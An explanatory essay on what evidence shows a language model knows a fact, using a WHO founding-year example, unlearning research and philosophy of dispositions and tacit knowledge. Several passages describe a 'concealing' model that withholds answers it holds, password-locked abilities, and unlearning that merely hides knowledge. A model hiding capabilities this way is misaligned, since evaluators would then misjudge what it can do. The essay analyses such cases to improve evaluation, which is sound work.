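# What Evidence Should Count as a Neural Network Knowing Something

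## What the question is and what can be observed in a network

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Its developers do not write facts into it. A training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program's output fits the examples, and whatever the network has learned is somewhere in those numbers. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text and can answer questions about it. They also give wrong answers, for reasons that vary widely.

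Suppose a tester asks four language models, "Was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949?", and all four answer 1949, but each has a different history behind its answer. The correct year is 1948. According to WHO, its constitution dates from July 1946 and established the organisation when it entered into force on 7 April 1948.

- The *untaught model* never met the fact. Nothing in its training text gave the year or offered a way to work it out.
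- The *wording-bound model* has the fact but fails on this wording. Give it the unfinished sentence "The World Health Organization came into being in the year" and it writes 1948.
- The *concealing model* has the fact and withholds it. Its training has left it with a tendency to answer this question wrongly although it could answer correctly.
- The *unlearned model* used to answer 1948. Its developers then put it through unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact.

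The answer alone is not enough to tell these models apart. "Unlearning" also names only the aim of the training, which may have erased the answer or may have only concealed it, so that the model still contains the answer but does not give it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) draws much the same distinction between removing information and making it harder to access. The WHO question comes from that paper and is useful here because general knowledge is not enough to answer it. A rough idea of what the WHO is rules out a founding date a million years ago, but it does not favour 1948 over 1949.

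*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares the untaught model to an empty shelf, and the wording-bound model to a shelf that holds the fact but whose key is lost. Ordinary accuracy scores count both as the same error, although an empty shelf calls for a larger model or more training text, and a lost key for better use of what the model already holds. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) draws its comparison from human memory, where a speaker can have a word's meaning in mind but fail to recall its sound.

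### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these tokens with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that represents what the token might mean. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer the model updates them with information from earlier tokens. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

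A network's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what it computes. They stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the temporary values it computes while processing one input, including the vectors in every layer. If a model holds the year 1948 between questions, it holds it in the weights. When the model receives the question about the WHO, it uses its weights to compute activations from the question, and the year may or may not appear in those activations.

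After its last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The usual formula, the softmax, gives token *i* with score *zᵢ* the probability exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*). Suppose each year is a single token and every other token scores too low to matter. If "1949" scores 2.8 and "1948" scores 2.0, the model gives 1949 a probability of 69% and 1948 a probability of 31%.

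The software around the model then picks a token. If it always takes the most probable one, the user sees 1949 every time. If it samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, a little under a third of the answers will be 1948. Even with sampling, about one in twenty testers who asked eight times would see 1949 every time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model repeats the whole computation for the next one.

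A tester also has to consider the possible answers when interpreting the 31%. With only two years to choose from, 31% on the correct one is worse than chance. If the question had instead left the year open, 31% on the correct year out of a whole century would suggest that the model had encountered something relevant.

The weights get most of their content in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes developers feeding the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. When a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the true token more probable. If the founding year of the WHO leaves a trace in the weights, it does so because it helps the network predict sentences about the WHO, not because anyone entered it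 as an item.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, favour the kinds of answers human raters liked, or perform better in one field. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so what the model learns can carry over into every later conversation. A prompt, which is the text a user supplies, changes only the activations.

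### Where evidence can be found

A tester cannot look for 1948 directly in the weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that people cannot readily interpret a model's weights, and that there is no clean way to find one training example in them and delete it, as one would delete an entry from a database. A tester has to gather evidence about the weights indirectly, from three places.

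A model's outputs are the easiest to observe. They include the text it produces and, where the developer exposes them, the probabilities behind it. Anyone with an account can collect the text, so Calderon and colleagues, who wanted to compare leading commercial models without access to their weights, defined all their measures in terms of answers. Only someone who can run the model and record its internal values can observe its activations. The third thing a tester can observe is how the model's answers change when it is fine-tuned. This requires a copy of the weights or a fine-tuning service, and usually a second model for comparison, since a number of training steps means little by itself.

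Five kinds of test draw on these places.

| Test | What the tester does | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Puts the question in several wordings and formats, more than once each, and counts the correct answers. | Outputs |
| A few examples | Shows the model a handful of solved questions of the same kind and checks whether it now answers correctly. | Outputs |
| Relearning speed | Measures how little further training brings back a lost answer or ability, and compares this with a never-taught baseline, a model that never trained on the material in question. | Response to further training |
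| Probes | Trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the model's activations. | Activations |
| Analysis of representations by intervention | Alters chosen activations and sees whether the answer changes with them. | Activations and outputs together |

The last two both involve looking inside the network. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divides such methods into those that observe and those that intervene. A probe that can read 1948 off the activations shows that they contain the year, but the tester has to intervene to find out whether the network uses it when composing an answer.

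### Facts and capabilities

Calderon and colleagues define a fact as a proposition that links a subject and an object, such as the WHO and the year it was founded. A capability is the ability to do a kind of task, such as adding three-digit numbers or translating from Danish. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) covers only knowing that something is so and sets aside knowing how to do something, for which it cites Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work.

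Facts and skills behave differently under testing. A fact is so short that a careless prompt or a single training example can reveal it to the model, and the test then creates the knowledge it was supposed to detect. A skill such as addition can't be taught in a sentence, but practice on some sums helps with others, which rules out an experiment that works for facts. If facts are independent, meaning that learning some doesn't help in guessing the others, a tester can fine-tune a model on some of them and test it on the rest. Any success above chance must then come from something the model already had. Deeb and Roger judged one existing question set unsuitable for this design partly because some of its questions tested skills.

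Capabilities also come in degrees. If a model adds three-digit numbers correctly six times in ten, or only when it writes out the intermediate steps, "it can add" and "it cannot add" are both poor descriptions. A useful statement about a capability specifies how well the model performs and what help it had. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show the best performance it is capable of, including giving it this kind of help.

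### Evidence that a model knows and evidence that it does not

Some researchers would object to the word "knows" before any test was run. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the debate, reports one proposal that large language models have only "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections useful for prediction, and a reply from other cognitive scientists that the models know nothing in the human sense. The four models differ whichever side is right. Even a critic who rejects the word has reason to care that the concealing model can produce the founding year and the untaught model cannot.

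Wang and colleagues use about the simplest definition available, under which a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if its output belongs to the set of correct answers. Nothing follows from a wrong answer. Even a correct answer can be weak evidence, because a model with no information about the WHO will get a two-choice question about it right half the time. Answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. Fierro and colleagues describe a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but gives "Hamburg" when the same fact is put in a clumsier sentence.

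Calderon and colleagues use two definitions to deal with this. A model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context that resembles its training text. It *knows* the fact if it correctly answers every question in a set that varies the phrasing and includes both questions that ask for the object and questions that ask for the subject. A question counts as answered correctly if more than half of the model's gradable answers to it are correct. By these definitions, the model that depends on particular wording encodes the founding year but does not know it.

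It is harder to show that a model lacks a fact than that it has one. A single way of extracting the fact is enough to show that the model has it, if guessing or a hint in the prompt cannot explain the result, but showing that the model lacks it requires ruling out every way, including those nobody has tried. The pattern of errors helps a little. *KScope* (2025), a scheme for classifying what models know, uses the term "absent knowledge" when a model's answers spread over all the options and "consistent wrong knowledge" when they settle on one incorrect option. A model that was never taught the fact might well waver between 1948 and 1949, but it might also pick whichever option comes last and answer 1949 every time. A model concealing the fact could produce either pattern.

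The absence of a fact from a network can be defined exactly. Deeb and Roger ask what would have happened to the weights if the WHO had begun in 1949. If the weights would have been predictably different, they carry information about the year. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *θ* the weights after the original training and *U*(*θ*) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact completely if and only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) is zero. Someone with the weights and unlimited skill in reading them could then do no better than toss a coin. The untaught model meets this condition from the start. Nobody can rerun history to check the condition for the other models, so in practice every test is an estimate. A failed attempt to recover the year is stronger evidence of absence the more likely the attempt was to succeed if the year had been there.

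### Why the question is a practical one

AI developers now publish judgments of this kind with each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 places the model above one threshold for chemical and biological risk and below a higher one, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty". Placing the model below the higher threshold implies that it lacks certain capabilities. The same document also shows how outputs can mislead. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks. A tester who tried only Fable would be measuring the safeguards along with the network.

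Such judgments can also change. OpenAI had said that its model Astra "might reach" the company's critical level of cybersecurity capability. In September 2026, its *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced that assessment with the finding that Astra does reach this level, citing additional evidence and evaluations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated the finding when the model was released two days later. Other companies have had to act while still uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

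Hirundo, a company that specialises in unlearning, offers to "selectively remove knowledge" from trained models, and in a March 2026 press release it described its product as one that "permanently removes the underlying representations" of unwanted behaviours and confidential data. Bogen and colleagues warn against conflating two things called unlearning: removing the influence of training data from the weights, and suppressing content in the outputs. The standard way to achieve removal is to train a new model from scratch without the data, which is very expensive and still doesn't guarantee that the model lacks the knowledge. A model that never saw the WHO's founding year could still infer it from a sentence about the organisation's fiftieth anniversary in 1998. Hirundo's claim concerns the weights, but the support it cites consists of benchmark scores from before and after the procedure.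 Those scores measure outputs, and a model that had merely stopped giving the answers could get the same scores.

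## Knowledge as a disposition to answer or act

Adults can think about only a few of their beliefs at once. The encyclopedia entry *Belief* gives the examples that we have heads and that it is the twenty-first century, and people can go for weeks without thinking about either. Someone who knows the founding year of the WHO still knows it while asleep. Many philosophers explain this by treating belief and knowledge as dispositions, which are properties that show only under suitable conditions. Fragility is the usual example. A fragile glass would break if something struck it, and it is fragile even if nothing ever does.

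The view that knowledge is a disposition to answer or act fits language models fairly well. Between questions, a model computes nothing and has only its weights, so whatever it knows then must lie at least partly in what it would do if given a question. It is hard to say which questions count, and under what conditions.

### Ryle on capacities and tendencies

The classic statement of this view is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle held that words such as "know" and "believe" mostly describe what people can do and are inclined to do, and only rarely report hidden inner events. Kittle explains in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (2023) that Ryle equated knowing how to do something with having the ability to do it.

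A belief can show in many kinds of behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person says so without hesitation, agrees when others say it, skates warily and warns people off. Asking a model the WHO question once tests only one of many such responses. The model might also correct a text that gives the wrong year, or work out how old the organisation was in 2000.

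When only some of the expected responses are present, there may be no clear answer to whether a person or model knows something. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) defends a view inspired by Ryle's, partly because it can handle "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. The wording-bound model, which correctly completes a sentence about the WHO but fails the question, looks like such a case.

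Ryle also distinguished "know", a capacity verb for someone who can get things right, from "believe", a tendency verb for what someone is prone to say and do. The concealing model has the capacity to answer 1948 but a tendency to answer 1949. Whether it "believes" 1948 is debatable, but a tester who wants to know what the model could output under other conditions is asking about its capacity.

### Having a fact and being ready to learn it

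A dispositional account of knowledge is too generous if it puts no limits on the conditions under which a model must answer correctly. Even the untaught model would count as knowing the year, because it is disposed to answer 1948 if someone tells it the year first.

"Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (Robert Audi, 1994) distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a person already holds but is not thinking of, from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief on considering the matter. For example, most readers have long believed that Paris is in France, but few had formed the belief that the WHO is younger than the Eiffel Tower before reading it here, although they would have agreed to it at once.

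An earlier version of this distinction appears in Aristotle's *De Anima*, which describes three ways of being a knower. Someone who has never studied grammar is a knower in the sense that humans can learn it. Someone who has studied grammar can use it at will. Someone who is recognising a letter A at this moment is exercising the knowledge. An untaught model that would pick up the founding year from one training example is like the person who has not studied. A model that holds the year is like the trained grammarian, even while it is processing a question about something else.

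For a tester, the distinction depends on where the year came from. If a model answers 1948 when a question is reworded, the year was already in its weights and the new wording only prompted it. If the model answers 1948 after fine-tuning on a sentence that contains the year, it may have learned the year from that sentence, which is why the comparison with a never-taught baseline matters.

### Masks and finks

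The simplest way to define a disposition is with a conditional. For example, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Philosophers have found two kinds of counterexample to such definitions, and close analogues of both arise when people test models.

Sometimes something blocks a disposition's effect but leaves the disposition in place. A glass in thick packing does not break when it falls, but it is still fragile. Philosophers call the packing a mask. Alexander Bird's "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998) makes the same point with poison, which is still poisonous even if a person who swallows it survives by promptly taking the antidote. A refusal can mask a model's disposition to answer in the same way. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a perfect filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The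 model and filter together then lack the ability to produce such outputs, but the model itself still has that ability and would show it if someone removed the filter.

A filter that blocks a model's answers is outside the model, just as packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking is outside the glass. A trained tendency to refuse is in the weights, along with whatever it masks, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can contain a mask for its own disposition. One could say that the model can answer but is inclined not to, or that training has made it unable to answer. The choice between these descriptions matters most when the model always refuses, a case discussed below.

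The other kind of counterexample involves a disposition that appears or disappears because of the test. C. B. Martin's "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) describes a dead electrical wire connected to a device, the "electro-fink", that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live at that instant. Anyone who touches the wire to test it will find current, although it was dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever someone touches it. Philosophers call such dispositions finkish.

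Retraining can act as a fink by creating or removing the disposition being tested. Fine-tuning on the founding year can give a model a disposition to answer 1948 that it lacked before. Fine-tuning on other material can overwrite a fact the model had, so that the tester wrongly concludes the model never had it. A refusal masks the disposition without changing it. A tester who suspects a mask therefore has reason to change the conditions, while one who suspects a fink has reason to worry that the test itself altered the disposition.

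David Lewis proposed a repair in "Finkish Dispositions" (1997). Roughly, a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the glass kept that property long enough after the blow. The live wire that would go dead now counts as live, because the property that makes it live would have carried the current had it stayed. For a model, the corresponding question is whether its weights before the test would help produce the answer. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so its results are only indirect evidence. A good way to get that evidence is to fine-tune the model on some of a set of independent facts and test it on the rest.

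### Access tables

Masks and finks concern whether a disposition is present. The wording-bound model raises a different problem, since it has the year available for one purpose but not for another. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, treat this as the normal condition of anything that stores information. An ordinary telephone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but computer hackers of the early 1980s prized the one sorted by number because it let them find the name behind a number immediately.

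Elga and Rayo give the human example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies immediately that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he cannot produce the name. If we say simply that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, we predict that he will answer both questions, and if we say that he does not, we predict that he will answer neither. Elga and Rayo instead describe him with an access table. Each row names an elicitation condition, meaning a situation that calls for a response, and gives the information immediately available to him in it.

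They consider a rival account, which they compare to Audi's. On this account, Jack has no belief about the flat until the question about Beatrice prompts him to form one. They reply by asking what it was about Jack beforehand that made the answer come so easily. If it was a memory, a full description of Jack has to include which questions bring the memory back, and that information amounts to an access table.

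A table for the four models in the opening example might look like this. All four answer 1949 to the question in the top row. The cells show the information available to each model.

| Elicitation condition | Untaught | Wording-bound | Concealing | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question "1948 or 1949?" | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant | 1948 | 1948 if the training concealed the answer; nothing relevant if it erased it |
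| An unfinished sentence about the founding | Nothing relevant | 1948 | 1948 | As above |
| The question, after a text that contains the year | 1948 | 1948 | 1948 | 1948 |

The concealing model gives 1949 even though 1948 is available to it in the top row. Elga and Rayo allow for this, because an access table predicts what someone will do only in combination with what that person wants. A tester therefore cannot fill in the table by simply recording the model's answers. An incorrect answer could mean that the information was unavailable in that condition, or that it was available but something else in the model determined the output.

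The bottom row shows why access under at least one condition is too weak a standard for knowledge. Every model passes there because the text states the year. Elga and Rayo likewise decline to say that a person believes whatever is accessible on at least one row. As a rule of thumb, they suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with having it. They also warn that dividing the conditions too finely would turn the table into a bare list of responses. Forty wordings of the WHO question don't need separate rows if the model responds to them in the same way.

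The tables do not specify how the information becomes available when it is needed. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who want fast delivery and do not care whether the shop had the book in stock or printed it on demand. A model that has stored 1948 and a model that quickly works it out from a fiftieth anniversary in 1998 would have the same entry. Their later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), replaces the all-or-nothing entries with a separate set of degrees of confidence for each condition. That suits language models, which might give 1948 a probability of 31% after one wording and 90% after another.

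Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, objects that such models of the mind are still too crude. People can often combine two or three things they know and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight, and dividing their information into compartments does not explain why. Information may also be in the wrong format or hard to find among everything else. The objection applies to language models too. A table can show that a language model fails when a question needs eight facts at once, but not whether the model lacked one of the facts or failed to combine them.

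### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

Harding and Sharadin apply the dispositional idea to capabilities. They start from an old analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The full version requires that, under some set of background conditions and reliably across many queries, the model does X successfully whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X.

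The conditional is meant to exclude success by coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it has followed the instruction without adding the numbers. Similar coincidences occur in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences shared. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

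Harding and Sharadin use a test of behaviour to decide whether a model is trying to do a task, so nobody needs to suppose that it has a will. The model's output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, but not when the change is irrelevant. If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should alter its answer, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. A model that passes this test but gets its sums wrong counts as having tried to add and failed.

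The tester then discards outputs that do not count as attempts and measures accuracy among the rest. Suppose a model receives 100 sums, declines 60 and gets 38 of the other 40 right. Its raw accuracy is 38%, but its accuracy on the sums it attempts is 95%. Harding and Sharadin caution that the fewer queries a model attempts, the weaker the evidence. In this example, the 40 sums might have been the easy ones.

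Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns a list of tokens into scores, which its weights and architecture determine. They treat the prompt, the method of picking a token from the scores and any filters as background conditions, which a tester may vary to find the model's best performance. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, justified by the way evaluators work: what stays fixed in every test of a model may as well count as part of it. On this convention, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are one model in two settings, because they share weights. A password-locked model, which shows an ability only when a set phrase is present, counts as having that ability because the phrase is a background condition. Fine-tuning changes the weights and so makes a new model, although Harding and Sharadin accept that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect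 evidence that the old model already had the ability. That evidence is weak for a single fact, because a model can learn one from a single example.

The account has most trouble with a model trained so perfectly to refuse some task that no prompt would ever get it to try. Harding and Sharadin think most people would say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the account would count it as able. Keith Lehrer raised the same difficulty about people in 1968. In Kittle's version, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets and cannot bring himself to try to take one. He would succeed if he tried, but it seems wrong to say that he can take one.

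Harding and Sharadin point to a possible amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues, which also requires that there be something the agent is in a position to try that would lead to success. For a language model, they suggest measuring this by how probable the relevant outputs are. The perfect refuser then counts as unable, as most people would expect. Kittle argues that the amendment does not escape Lehrer's objection even for people, so it is not a secure repair. Even if the amendment works, "This model cannot do X" would be true of the perfect refuser while its weights still held everything needed for X, and further training might bring the ability back. The amended analysis could therefore support a claim about what users can get from the model today, but not a claim that the knowledge is gone.

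The test for trying can misclassify the concealing model. Suppose the model gives a wrong founding year for each organisation in a list, and sticks to that year however the tester words the question. Its answers change with the organisation but not with the wording, so it passes as a model that tries to give founding years and fails. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that an evaluator may have to look inside the model. Sometimes more questions will help. A model that was guessing on 20 independent two-choice questions would get all 20 wrong about once in a million times (0.5²⁰). A model with that score very probably has the answers and is avoiding them, which explains the score better than a failed attempt does. A model that was wrong less consistently would be much harder to classify.

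### Whether knowledge needs belief or justification

So far, we have treated a model as knowing the right answer if it can produce it for the right reason. Philosophers have traditionally also required, usually, that the knower believe the answer and have some justification for it.

Colin Radford's "Knowledge—By Examples" (1966) challenged the view that knowing something requires believing it. In his example, Jean, a French Canadian, insists that he knows no English history. When a friend quizzes him, he correctly says that Elizabeth I died in 1603, and he gets several other dates right or nearly right. He thinks he is guessing, but he once learned the dates and has forgotten doing so. Radford concluded that Jean knows when Elizabeth died without believing it or being sure of it. One can reply that Jean does believe it without realising it, or that someone so unsure does not know.

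Whichever reply is right, the example is a reason to be careful about treating expressed confidence as evidence. Suppose a model answers 50 independent two-choice questions about dates, describes its answers as guesses, and gets 40 right. Random guessing would get at least 40 right in only about one of every 84,000 such tests. The model has information about the dates, and the fact that it calls its answers guesses is poor evidence that it doesn't.

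Fierro and colleagues, whose *Defining Knowledge* compares the way language-model researchers use the word with the way philosophers do, set out five definitions:

- Knowledge is true belief.
- Knowledge is true belief for which the believer has a justification.
- Knowledge is a basic state of its own kind, which no combination of belief and other ingredients adds up to. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this view.
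- Knowledge is belief that arises from intellectual virtue, such as care with evidence. This definition comes from Linda Zagzebski.
- Knowledge is a matter of predictive accuracy, a definition that draws on J. L. Austin.

They also surveyed 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions they preferred and whether language models can be said to know. The definitions call for different evidence. High scores on a varied set of questions are strong evidence of predictive accuracy but weaker evidence of justification, since a model might answer 1948 either because the year was common in its training text or because it had a good reason to connect the year with the WHO. The virtue definition may exclude language models altogether, however well they answer. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, focus on the traditional definition and ask what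 other form of knowledge language models might have if they do not meet it.

One account of knowledge as a disposition is the "instrumental knowledge" that Yildirim and Paul (2023) grant language models in *From task structures to world models*. A model has it if it gives sufficiently successful answers to a suitably wide range of prompts. They contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which depends on a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of the things it represents. To show how a model might have one without the other, they asked GPT-4 whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It chose the ball on the box, which they considered correct, in all ten trials. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", it gave the opposite answer in eight trials out of ten. GPT-4 was a leading model then, and newer ones may well pass. The result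 also counts against GPT-4 without any appeal to world models, since someone who judged it only by its dispositions would notice that an irrelevant rewording changed its answer.

Models that behave alike pose a harder challenge to the dispositional view. Many philosophers think that believing something requires having a representation of it, and Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's attempt to do without that requirement. Suppose two models, asked for a founding year, answer 1948 in every condition a tester can devise. One has stored the year, and the other calculates it each time from the date of the fiftieth anniversary. Judged by their dispositions, they know the same thing. A developer who wanted to remove the founding year would still have to treat them differently, because the second model has no stored year to erase and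 could keep giving the answer as long as it retained the anniversary date and could subtract.

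## Tacit knowledge and the structure inside the knower

Some philosophers hold that knowledge depends on what inside the knower produces the answers, as well as on the disposition to give them. On this view, the model that has stored the WHO's founding year and the one that subtracts 50 from an anniversary date may differ in what they know, though they would know the same thing if knowledge were only a disposition to answer. These philosophers developed the view mainly by thinking about how people understand language, and one of them, Martin Davies, applied it to neural networks as early as 1990.

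### Rules that speakers follow but cannot state

English speakers say "a big red balloon" and notice something wrong with "a red big balloon", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Noam Chomsky argued in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) that speakers know a whole grammar in this way. Their knowledge is tacit, meaning it guides what they say and accept even though they cannot report it.

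Michael Polanyi also wrote about tacit knowledge, but he meant skills. His best-known remark, from 1966, is that "we can know more than we can tell". He worked out a formula for how a cyclist steers to stay upright, and pointed out that learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride. By contrast, if Chomsky is right, a linguist who writes down a grammar has stated what the speaker knows. The founding year of the WHO is easy to state, so a model that holds the year without showing it is more like Chomsky's speaker than Polanyi's cyclist. Polanyi's idea fits some other capabilities better, such as telling a joke well.

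W. V. Quine objected to Chomsky in 1970 that different sets of rules can fit a speaker's behaviour equally well. If the speaker cannot say which set they follow, it is unclear what would make one set the correct description. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, raises the same problem for neural networks. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may be responding to the ears or to the pupils of the eyes, and its score on ordinary pictures is consistent with either.

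### A language of 100 sentences

Gareth Evans took up Quine's challenge in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using a language small enough to write out in full. It has ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, which makes 100 sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

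A theory of this language could have 100 axioms, or starting statements, each giving the meaning of one whole sentence. It could instead have 20 axioms, one for each name and predicate, with a rule for combining them. Each sentence has the same meaning under both theories. Two speakers who had learned the language, one in each way, would therefore translate all 100 sentences identically, so no test on those sentences could tell them apart.

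According to Evans, the two speakers differ in what causes their understanding. A single state helps explain why the speaker who knows the words understands all ten sentences containing *a*, whereas the speaker who knows only whole sentences has ten unconnected states, one for each sentence. This difference shows when the speakers learn or forget something.

Suppose a teacher explains the 19 sentences that contain *a* or *F* (*Fa* contains both). A learner who picks up words has then met all 20 words and can work out the other 81 sentences without help, while a learner who picks up whole sentences needs 81 more lessons. Now suppose both have learned the whole language and then forget part of it. If the word learner forgets what *a* refers to, they lose all ten sentences containing *a*. The sentence learner might lose any ten. If those ten were random, the chance that they would all share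 a name or a predicate is 20 divided by the number of ways to choose ten sentences from 100, or about one in 870 billion.

Joint loss is still not conclusive. The second speaker might keep the 100 translations in a filing cabinet, with one drawer for each name. A fire in one drawer would then destroy ten translations, even though they never depended on a common axiom. Learning gives better evidence here, because a filing cabinet contains only the translations someone has put in it.

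Evans described tacit knowledge of an axiom as a disposition, but he wanted the disposition to be a real internal state that explains the speaker's understanding. A disposition alone would not be enough, because anyone who understands all 100 sentences is trivially disposed to understand the ten that contain *a*, however they manage it. Davies made Evans's requirement explicit in terms of causal structure. Wherever the theory derives several meanings from one axiom, one mechanism in the speaker must help produce all the corresponding pieces of understanding. Heal (1994) restates the requirement for any body of tacit knowledge: each proposition needs its own element inside the person, and the causal relations among these elements must match the logical relations among the propositions.

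By this standard, the two WHO models know different things. Changing the anniversary date in the model that subtracts would also change its answer about the founding year, while the same change in the other model would leave its answer at 1948. A defender of the dispositional view could fairly reply that a tendency to lose two answers together is another disposition, but would then have to accept that a tester must look beyond the answers a model gives in its present state.

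### States cut off from the rest of what someone knows

Wright (1986) distinguishes two readings of tacit knowledge of axioms. A speaker might implicitly believe the axioms, or might only have dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, within limits that the axioms describe. Evans preferred the second reading, on which tacit knowledge of an axiom is not a belief, and explained why with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food, whereas a person who believes that the food is bad can also warn a friend or ask the shop for a refund.

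Stephen Stich had already called states of the limited kind subdoxastic, from the Greek for "belief", because they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs themselves. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gives an example from vision. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a random pattern of dots, one with each eye. If Julesz had shifted part of one copy sideways, they saw that part standing in front of the rest or behind it. Something in their visual system must have registered the shift, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer.

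Stich argues that such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People normally have conscious access to their beliefs and can report them, and beliefs combine freely with other beliefs to produce new ones. For example, a speaker whose stored grammar includes a rule *r* might come to believe that if *r* is a rule of English, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who believed *r* would conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker will not, because the stored rule does not combine with the speaker's belief about Chomsky.

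The two features need not go together. A later essay with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, considers someone who is disposed to judge that a rule holds but not to infer anything about Chomsky from it. A language model could likewise state the founding year when asked but fail to use it to work out the organisation's age. A tester can leave open the question of consciousness and check whether the model outputs the fact when asked and whether it uses the fact in other tasks.

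Suppose a probe decodes the year 1948 from a model's activations, but the model answers 1949. This result is compatible with three situations, so it does not by itself show that the year is subdoxastic.

- The network makes no use of the year. This is less than a subdoxastic state, because Stich's examples all help to cause something.
- The network uses the year for one narrow purpose, perhaps to predict the next word in sentences of a certain form. Here Stich's term fits well.
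- The year could feed into many answers, but the model's training has left it with a tendency that keeps the year out of them.

Stich's paper also bears on the last situation. It discusses the unconscious beliefs of psychoanalysis and allows that a state people cannot report might still count as a belief if some mechanism actively blocks their access to it. A concealing model would meet that description. The probe alone cannot show which of the three situations holds, so it does not settle whether the model knows the year in any stronger sense than containing information about it.

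### Whether a network has separate beliefs at all

Stich later helped develop a more radical argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990). The paper begins from the everyday idea that people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also ordinarily assume that one belief can be active while another is not. Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. If he infers that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both, and there is normally a fact about which he used. The paper calls these assumptions propositional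 modularity.

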